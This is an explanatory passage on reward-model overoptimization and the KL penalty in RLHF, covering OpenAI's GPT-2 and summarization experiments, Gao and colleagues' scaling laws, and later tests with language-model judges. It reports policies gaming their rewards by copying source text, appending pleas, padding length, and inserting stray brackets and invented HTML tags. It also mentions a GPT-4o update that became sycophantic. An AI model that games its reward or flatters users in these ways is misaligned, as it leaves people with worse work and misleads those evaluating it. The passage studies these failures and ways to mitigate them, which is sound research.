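π*(bad) / π*(good) = π_ref(bad) / π_ref(good) × e^((r(bad) − r(good))/β)

Suppose the pretrained model produces a bad output 100,000 times less often than a good one, but the reward model scores the bad one 4 points higher. The table shows how the balance depends on β.

| β | Bad outputs for each good one |
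|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 trillion |

The two outputs are equally likely when 4/β equals log 100,000, at a β of about 0.35. Near this point, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 takes the policy from 3 bad outputs per 100 good ones to 89 bad outputs for every good one. The change is so large because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains.

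For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These values are well below 0.35 but not necessarily unsafe, because the crossover depends on how rare the bad output is and how much the reward model overrates it. At β = 0.1, a 4-point reward advantage can outweigh a rarity of up to e^40, or about 200 quadrillion to one.

The formula describes the optimal policy, but training can stop well short of it. For the sentiment classifier, the team estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from a smaller pretrained model and reweighting them. After 2 million training episodes, the trained policies still earned significantly less reward than this estimate, though further training largely closed the gap.

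Stopping training early can provide some protection that the formula leaves out, because training can reinforce only outputs that the policy samples. An output that starts with a probability of one in a billion will probably not come up in 2 million episodes, although it could if training first raised the probability of similar outputs.

### The pretrained model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the best policy, π*, as the posterior, with the pretrained model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In this interpretation, training with the penalty is a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

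For example, let a text's score be the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy produces the same distribution as sampling from the pretrained model and keeping only the inoffensive texts. A text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive keeps half its original weight before rescaling. With β = 0.1, it keeps only 0.5^10, or 0.1%, as if ten independent judges had to approve it. Setting β low therefore means trusting the reward model heavily, which is a mistake if the model makes the same error every time.

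Korbak and colleagues used this interpretation to explain why the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward model. A policy that maximizes reward alone should always produce the single highest-scoring output, a result they call distribution collapse. They argue that the penalty avoids this by making the pretrained model's variety part of the target. The amount of variety that remains depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues find that a very small β makes a nearly collapsed distribution the correct solution, so a better training algorithm would not prevent the collapse.

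Jacob Hilton, a coauthor of the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues, was more pragmatic. He expected that when training changes a policy only a little, any reasonable method of raising reward while controlling the change would work. He argued that developers could remove the KL term from the reward if they tuned PPO appropriately, because PPO's limits on each update would control how fast the policy moved. Limiting updates and stopping early arguably also keep the policy close to its prior, but changes can still accumulate over many updates, so Hilton's argument is strongest for short training runs.

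The KL penalty is useful when developers cannot trust the learned reward, because the pretrained model supplies information about sensible language that a few thousand comparisons leave out. Another objection is that developers who want varied outputs should reward variety directly and then optimize fully, which would be better if they could trust the reward.

The Bayesian interpretation also separates two kinds of failure. Developers can choose the wrong target distribution, or training can fail to reach the right one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on how to choose β and that every reward model is only a proxy.

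### Labels from the changing policy

Ziegler and colleagues compared online refitting, which they expected to keep the reward model reliable as the policy changed, with an offline version that used a frozen reward model and labels only for the pretrained model's outputs. In the online version, the number of labels required before training episode n was

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the initial number of labels and N is the final number. Halfway through training, three quarters of the later labels were already in, much as in the 2017 Atari experiments. The team retrained the reward model 19 times, starting from the pretrained model each time and using every label collected so far.

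In the style tasks, online labels made no clear difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models tied on sentiment, and labelers preferred the online model's descriptive text 52% of the time. Labelers preferred the offline models to the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons on sentiment and 86% on description. Increasing the offline labels to 20,000 brought little further gain.

The team suggested that online labels made no difference because these tasks needed so little data. The KL targets may also be part of the reason, since a policy that stays within 6 or 10 nats of the original model has less opportunity to produce text unlike the labeled samples.

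Online labels appeared more useful for summaries. The table shows how often labelers preferred the model trained online with 60,000 labels to each alternative. Each figure is based on 1,024 articles or posts, each judged by three labelers.

| Alternative | Reddit posts (TL;DR) | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 labels, offline | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 labels, online | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 labels, online | 79% | 47% |
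| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The paper's introduction puts the online model's advantage over the offline model on TL;DR at 71%, but its results give 64%. On ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, the online model led by about 3 points on news articles and 0.1 on Reddit posts. According to a footnote, the ROUGE gap may be largely noise, because training runs vary a lot and repeating them with human labelers is expensive.

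The model with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 on Reddit posts, and narrowly lost to the one with 15,000 on news articles. Extra labels should not make a model worse, so differences between runs can probably shift these results by 10 points or more. Online labels gave an advantage only slightly larger than that, but it appeared on both datasets. The team also noticed that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

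### Summarizers that copied

Labelers overwhelmingly preferred the online model's summaries to human-written ones, but they liked the first three sentences of the source text even better. The model had learned to copy, and whole copied sentences made up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

Copying usually keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit posts and 29 for news articles, compared with 6 for each dataset from the original GPT-2. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

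Labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries, even though the researchers found the human-written ones accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied from the text.

The reward model had therefore learned its labelers' preferences well, and the policy could earn high reward without exploiting an error in the model's predictions. As with the robot hand in front of the camera, the labelers' judgments were mistaken, so neither refitting the reward model nor using an ensemble would have corrected the problem.

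The KL penalty did not prevent copying because the pretrained model already copied occasionally. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general formula for this kind of change. For any trait g of an output, such as the share of copied sentences,

average g under π* − average g under π_ref = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance among the pretrained model's outputs. If copying tends to go with high values of e^(r/β), the best policy copies more than the pretrained model.

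The KL penalty for copying was small. When the original GPT-2 summarized news articles, it copied about 8% of its sentences directly from the source. If its sentences were independent, a policy that copied all three sentences of a summary would diverge from it by about 7.5 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.75 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation in the pretrained model's scores. For Reddit posts, where about 4% of sentences were copies and β was 0.03, the penalty would be about 0.3 points. Gibberish incurred a far larger penalty because it was so unlikely under the pretrained model.

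The starting rate of copying does not fully explain how much a model copied after reinforcement learning. The team trained another model on human-written summaries before applying reinforcement learning. On news articles, the share of its sentences that were copied started at about 16%, twice the original GPT-2's rate, but rose to only 30% after reinforcement learning. It is not clear why this increase was so much smaller than the copying model's. This model was also less accurate, with 20 of 30 news summaries correct, and labelers preferred the copying model in 74% of comparisons.

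The evaluation had the same weakness as training because its labelers came from the same company and followed the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because high ratings might show only that the policy had learned to satisfy those labelers. They published samples of the policy's outputs so that readers could judge them.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In another training run, a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce continuations that people disliked. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty in a way that kept the penalty working. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

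OpenAI did not publish the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an animated video, offers a plausible reconstruction. Reversing the sign of the whole penalized reward would give

−r + β log( π / π_ref )

This rewards low scores, but it also rewards moving away from the pretrained model, which leads to gibberish. If the same mistake also reversed the KL term before the code combined it with the score, the two reversals of that term would cancel out:

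−r − β log( π / π_ref )

The best policy is then proportional to π_ref × e^(−r/β). It favors the outputs with the lowest scores, while the KL penalty keeps them fluent. The penalty does little to discourage text that is likely under the pretrained model, and GPT-2 had learned from web pages, some of which presumably contained explicit text.

Additional honest labels could not correct this mistake. When labelers rated explicit text poorly, they helped the reward model learn to give it low scores, which the reversed sign turned into rewards. Even an entirely accurate reward model would have led to the same result.

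The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop the production line. It would have let a labeler who saw only explicit text stop the training.

### Why labeling moved to batches

Although the best summarizers had used online labels, Ziegler and colleagues decided to stop collecting labels continuously. The system had to gather labels and train both the reward model and the policy at the same time, so a bug in one part could break the whole process. The researchers also found it hard to debug one part without switching the others off.

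Quality control was another problem. The data company Scale AI typically had to return labels within about 30 minutes. It tested its workers by mixing in examples on which trusted labelers had agreed, but these all came from the pretrained model. As the policy's outputs became less like the pretrained model's, workers could in principle tell which examples were tests. By the time the system identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model. The team often discovered drops in quality only after a run had ended, and blamed these difficulties for its failure to notice and penalize copying.

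The OpenAI researchers planned to switch from online to batched data collection. People would label a batch of the pretrained model's outputs, and the team would train a reward model on those labels, then freeze it while training the policy. People would then label a batch from the new policy, and the team would retrain the reward model on all the data and repeat the process. This would give the researchers days instead of minutes to check labels, and let them improve one part of the system at a time. They cited a 2016 study of dialogue by Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that online and batched training performed similarly.

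The change addressed labeling mistakes and software problems, but it brought back the conditions under which Atari agents had exploited their reward models. In the new plan, the reward model would stay fixed for a whole training run, and until the next batch of labels arrived, only the KL penalty and the decision about when to stop training would limit exploitation.

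## Summaries rated by people at increasing optimization (2020)

A year after the GPT-2 experiments, an overlapping team at OpenAI switched to batched labeling and measured how hard it could optimize against a reward model before the results got worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked people to judge the summaries. Earlier experiments had done only parts of this. Ibarz and colleagues compared a frozen reward model's predictions with game scores. Paulus and colleagues collected human ratings, but for models whose reward was a fixed formula.

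The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. The main policies were models similar to GPT-3, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained them on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The team was motivated partly by AI safety, because they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

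### Batches and better-trained labelers

In 2019, labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were mediocre. Stiennon and colleagues responded by collecting data in batches, as planned in 2019, and by working much more closely with the labelers.

According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. New labelers practiced on examples that the researchers had already judged, and those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Before reading a post, labelers wrote what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

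On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their labelers on 46% of Reddit summaries and with each other on about 60%, but each choice was among four summaries instead of two. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and full agreement is 100%, agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 28% in 2019 to 54% in 2020, while agreement among researchers stayed at 46% or 47%.

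The 77% figure comes from comparing summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Across the reward model's training data, the estimate was 73%. It fell to about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same reinforcement-learning policy, so labels on optimized outputs were among the noisiest.

The copying problem of 2019 did not return. By one measure of overlapping word pairs, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied 46% of its summaries from the posts, slightly less than the 49% for the supervised model it started from. Better labels may partly explain this, but so may the supervised training, since the 2019 model that had first trained on human-written summaries copied only 6% of its sentences from Reddit posts.

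The team also checked whether labelers were wrong to prefer the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, as they had in 2019. Labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences in 20 of 143 cases. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article, so the preference that had looked like a shortcut was partly justified.

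### Four generations of reward models

Each policy trained against a fixed reward model, but the team built four generations of reward models during the project. It chose which policies to sample for labeling as it went, without a systematic plan. For each generation, the table shows the approximate number of comparisons used and the largest KL divergence from a supervised starting model among the policies whose summaries people had labeled.

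| Reward model | Comparisons | Farthest labeled policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11,000 | 0 nats |
| Second | 42,000 | 1.2 nats |
| Third | 47,000 | 3.2 nats |
| Fourth | 65,000 | 19 nats |

The KL penalty had the same form as in 2019, with the supervised model as the reference. Stiennon and colleagues gave two of the earlier reasons for using it, that it encourages exploration and variety and that it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

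The second reason implies a prediction: if developers weaken the penalty enough, the policy should reach outputs that the reward model misjudges.

### Weakening the penalty

To test how much optimization the reward model could withstand, the team trained policies against the third-generation version with 1.3 billion parameters, varying only the strength of the penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Because the reward model's scores predict how often people will prefer a summary, the team could plot predicted and actual preference on the same graph.

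With light optimization, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened further, human preference for the summaries fell behind the reward model's prediction and then declined. Eventually, the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference, so policies with higher scores tended to produce summaries that people liked less.

OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. The reward model was therefore useful up to roughly the highest scores that human-written summaries received. Above that, it was scoring text with few or no human-written equivalents.

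Three policies trained against this reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the supervised model. Halving β therefore increased the divergence fivefold. If scores were normally distributed, the formula for the best policy would give a fourfold increase.

The most heavily optimized policy that the team published samples from had a divergence of 250 nats. That averages about 5.2 nats per token over 48 tokens, so each token was typically about 180 times as likely under the new policy as under the supervised model. At 19 nats, each token was typically about 1.5 times as likely. The third reward model had labels only for policies within 3.2 nats, so both policies were well outside that range.

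The team then refitted the reward model. About 12,000 of the 18,000 comparisons added for the fourth generation included a summary from one of the three policies above. The team trained the final policies against this new model with β at 0.05. The smaller policy ended 18 nats from its starting point and the larger one 14 nats, both within the newly labeled range. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and the larger policy's about 70% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times the size of the smaller policy only 43% of the time.

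These results would be expected if refitting and the penalty work well together, with refitting extending the labels to a wider region and the penalty keeping the policy inside it. But the team did not repeat the experiment with the fourth reward model, so it is unknown whether the extra labels allowed more optimization before quality fell.

The curve also covers only one task, one early reward model and a few policies. Each point is a separate policy trained with a different β, so the curve doesn't follow any one policy through training. Nor does it show whether the penalty helped beyond limiting optimization. A policy trained without a penalty but stopped at the same reward-model score might have written equally good summaries. Testing this takes many more training runs, which is why Gao and colleagues later replaced the human judges with a gold reward model.

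As in 2019, the judges came from the pool that had labeled the training data, so the curve would not show any decline that these labelers could not see or did not mind. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes such a failure in 2025, when OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model sycophantic, yet users in comparison tests preferred it, although expert testers had noticed that something "felt off".

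### The same plea for every post

At 250 nats, the policy wrote much the same summary for every post. When a 28-year-old man posted about wanting to take up gymnastics, the policy described a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically", and ended with a rude demand for change and "pls". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate who secretly charged a friend rent used many of the same phrases, including the misspellings. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, unlike the gibberish GPT-2 had produced for the sentiment classifier.

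Another test by the team suggests where the pleas for help came from. The team took summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, which made them worse because the writers were not asking for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, and many of those asked for advice. A good summary of such a post often ends with a question, so the reward model could learn to score the question itself highly. A heavily optimized policy would then add a plea to every summary.

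The larger reward model mostly avoided this mistake, choosing the version with the question only about 26% of the time. But it did worse on another test, preferring a post's title repeated twice to the title alone about 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Larger reward models may therefore have different weaknesses, even if they are more accurate overall.

### A preference for length

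Stiennon and colleagues also asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model and other people preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and the human judges each preferred it about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. An appendix gives slightly different figures of 66.0% and 76.2%, but both sets show that the reward model undervalues improvements that shorten a summary.

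People showed some of the same bias and were less likely to recognize an improvement when it shortened the summary. The policies learned to write summaries close to the maximum length. When the team controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%, so length explains some but not most of the gain.

In the word-count example, the policy could keep exploiting a preference for length by writing ever longer answers. Here, the 48-token limit prevented this. The limit probably did more to contain the length bias than the KL penalty, because somewhat longer summaries were already common under the supervised model, so the penalty would barely discourage them.

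### Choosing the best of many summaries

Best-of-n sampling can also vary the amount of optimization, without training a new policy. The team drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller supervised model and scored them with three learned reward models and with ROUGE, which Paulus and colleagues had used as a reward.

Human preference peaked earlier for ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level, than for any of the reward models. A learned reward could therefore be optimized further than ROUGE before human preference declined. However, this test covers a narrow range compared with the reinforcement-learning experiment, because choosing from 2,048 samples corresponds to only about 6.6 nats.

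ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell from 70% to 62%. Some of this decline reflects summaries that were harder to compare, because labelers' agreement with each other fell from 71% to 60% on the same two sets of summaries.

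When best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries similar in quality. However, the reinforcement-learning policies were farther from the supervised model in KL divergence, so a developer can't apply a safe KL limit from one method to the other. For these summaries, the reward-model score was a better measure than KL divergence of how much each method had optimized.

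### The same β in other training runs

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarization system with Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained policies of three sizes with four random seeds each, and set β to 0.05, as OpenAI had. Two of the four smallest policies, which had 1 billion parameters, reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, compared with 18 for OpenAI's smaller policy.

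These two policies earned a higher reward than the other runs of that size, even after subtracting the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started writing long strings of words without spaces. A developer who chose runs by training reward would have picked the two worst.

Before any reinforcement learning, the smallest reward models agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, on only about 40% of comparisons, so some of the low ratings could reflect that earlier disagreement. The missing spaces are a clear fault regardless of the judge. The runs also show that a β that worked elsewhere may not produce a similar divergence, partly because its effect depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary.

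### Robots with "delusions"

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that others had seen similar behavior in robotics, citing *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019). In that work, DeepMind researchers trained a robot arm to lift and stack objects. People watched recordings of the robot and drew a curve showing its progress toward the goal over time. A reward model learned from these curves and scored a large archive of past recordings. The policy learned from the scored recordings without controlling the robot.

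When the researchers ran early policies on the robot, the policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues called "delusions", undesired behaviors that the reward model rewarded highly. A person then drew new curves for some of these episodes, and the team retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. The team typically repeated this cycle two or three times per task, until the reward model's predictions were satisfactory.

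Cabi and colleagues also saw policies exploit a learned reward, but they did not vary the amount of optimization or plot predicted reward against true success. Unlike the summarization experiment, their work therefore doesn't show performance rising and then falling.

The stacking task is more informative about refitting the reward model. The first policy picked up the block and dropped it, the second tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. The final policy stacked ordinary blocks in 60% of trials. However, each cycle also added new recordings of the robot, so the improvement may not have come from correcting errors in the reward model.

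In a separate experiment, a person refined the reward model while the robot learned to insert a USB key. The success rate passed 80% within eight hours, with about 65 new curves in addition to 100 annotated demonstrations. The experiment did not include a comparison with a frozen reward model. Cabi and colleagues wanted to make robot learning practical for many tasks. They treated delusions as an ordinary fault to find and relabel, and did not connect them to the wider risks of AI.

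## Overoptimization curves and what they showed about the KL penalty (2022–2026)

In the 2020 summarization experiment, human approval rose and then fell, but every point on that curve required a newly trained policy and many paid judgments. Gao and colleagues made such curves much cheaper to measure by replacing the human judges with a large reward model, which let them vary one factor at a time, including the KL penalty. In their test, the penalty improved true quality no more than stopping training early would have. Later tests have given conflicting results on whether it does more, partly because researchers have implemented the penalty differently and used it with very different rewards.

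### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues borrowed their setup from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. With it, they labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

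They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold reward model. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in the experiment that tested it.

As optimization continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. The labels contained no random mistakes, so the decline came from the mismatch between the proxy and the gold reward model. The setup's main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it cannot reproduce cases in which people misjudge the outputs, such as the robot hand in front of the camera. They also warn that reward models resemble each other, so a proxy may match another reward model more closely than it would match human judgments.

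### Two laws for the gold reward

The team measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy at 4 nats has d = 2, and one at 100 nats has d = 10. For best-of-n sampling, the measurements fit

gold reward = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning they fit

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimated the coefficients α and β in these laws separately for each method and reward model. This β is different from the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.

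The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, which gives a peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

with a gold reward of β times that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is about 20 nats. The table follows this invented case past the peak.

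| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The curve is broad near its peak. A developer who stops at half the peak's KL divergence loses only about 5% of the possible gain, and one who stops at twice the peak's loses about 8%. Under this law, the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, whatever the coefficients are. The peak's location, however, is very sensitive to the coefficients, and lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to 106.

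For best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.2 would put the peak at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 samples.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

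Larger proxy reward models had lower values of β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the same α could be used for every proxy size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of all sizes predicted the gold reward model's choices barely better than chance. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold reward, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

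The larger of the two policies tested did not exploit the proxy more. It had 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes, and the researchers caution that the scaling laws could break down for systems able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

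### What α and β might measure

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different forms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent noise, the gold reward would also rise in proportion to d, but less steeply. They therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart. If the proxy rose by 1.5 points per unit of d and α were 1, a third of the apparent gain would be noise that the optimizer had selected. Causal Goodhart would look much the same on these curves.

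"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term, which bends the curve downward, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, larger reward models have a lower β because they remain accurate over a wider range of outputs.

The division is only approximate. A straight line did not fit the proxy scores well enough to predict them at larger distances. In the reinforcement-learning law, α is the gold reward at d = 1, so measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would move that point and shift part of β into α, even though the errors would be the same.

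The size of the errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are very rare, the best policy under a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty weakens. Its measurements of reward models were consistent with light tails. Taken alone, this suggests that weakening the penalty should be safe, but the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, possibly because a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In the word-count example, the error grows steadily as answers get longer and worse, without any rare, enormous mistakes.

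### The penalty as a way of stopping early

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using penalties of different strengths. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, but an unpenalized policy had the same gold reward when it reached the same distance during training.

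In the invented case above, a penalty that holds the policy at 20 nats yields a gold reward of 1.8, the same as stopping an unpenalized run at 20 nats. A weaker penalty that lets the policy settle at 80 nats yields only 1.1. The penalty can therefore prevent a large loss of true quality, but the developer has to measure that quality to find the right strength, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks.

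The penalty increased the proxy reward at any given KL divergence. This makes sense because a penalized policy benefits from undoing changes that increase KL divergence without raising the proxy reward. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

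The researchers were less sure of this result than of their others because they had mostly used PPO's default settings and had seen signs that the outcome could depend heavily on those settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the policy's total drift, so even the runs without an explicit KL penalty had some KL control. The researchers did not know why this indirect control seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

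Readers asked Gao and colleagues whether they had quantified the equivalence with early stopping, and whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one at the same KL distance had learned similar things. The claim rested on overlapping curves in a plot, and the team had no data at hand on how far apart the two policies were. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that they cannot be the same policy, because the penalized one earns more proxy reward. They could therefore behave differently on unusual prompts even if their average gold rewards match. The paper also notes that stopping at a chosen KL divergence is an implicit form of KL regularization. Gao and colleagues' result therefore doesn't weaken the case for limiting distance, and only casts doubt on whether an explicit penalty is a better way to do it.

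### Tests with language-model judges

More recent systems often take their reward from a language model that grades each response. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted the gold-reward setup to such judges. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, graded responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to predict its grades. Policies trained against judges that graded without first reasoning in writing usually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Much like larger reward models in 2022, larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but they did not prevent it.

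Liu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against their largest such judge, which had 14 billion parameters, using KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every policy exploited the judge in a similar way. They saw this as consistent with the 2022 result and left the penalty out of their main experiments.

The sweep covers one judge and one policy, and a heavier penalty might have worked. The penalty weights are also hard to interpret because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rescales the reward. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, this division makes the reward ten times as large, so a penalty weight of 0.1 has the effect of 0.01 on the original scale. As more responses approach the maximum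 score, the differences between their scores probably shrink, which would weaken the penalty relative to the judge's score as exploitation begins.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues obtained results more favorable to the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other was a score from 1 to 5, given by a small language model that saw the correct answer. The table shows the share of test problems the trained policies solved.

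| Training | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the automatic rule, the KL penalty made the smaller policy worse and did not improve the larger one. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger policy useful, while training without it ruined the policy. The penalty's advantage for the smaller policy was within the variation between runs. Policies trained without regularization had learned to exploit the judge by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags.

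Early stopping might have rescued the unpenalized policies here, since accuracy peaked early in training and then fell. A further experiment is more informative on that point. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of policy to follow instructions, using reward models fitted to the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the results. They stopped every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts. The penalty still helped:

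| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

These figures are win rates against reference responses. They are evidence against the idea that a penalty is only a substitute for early stopping, although the comparison is slightly biased toward the penalty because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, while the unregularized version had no strength to tune. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

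*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much larger benefit. Adding a KL term to the paper's own training method, PPR, kept reward hacking at or below 0.7% on a strict measure, compared with 42% to 55% without the term. The smallest weight, 0.01, was nearly as effective as the largest, and heavier weights mainly reduced accuracy. One prompt still produced some hacking, which declined as the weight increased. The effectiveness of such a light penalty is surprising, because with an ordinary KL penalty at that weight, one extra point of reward would offset 100 nats of divergence. The result may therefore depend on details of PPR, and it does not settle how well the standard penalty works.

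### Different ways to code the penalty

Part of the disagreement may come from the code. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the responses that the policy happens to produce. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates. For each token, they are

log(π/π_ref) and π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

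Both estimates give the right KL divergence on average, but the second varies less from sample to sample. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. These choices can push the policy in different directions.

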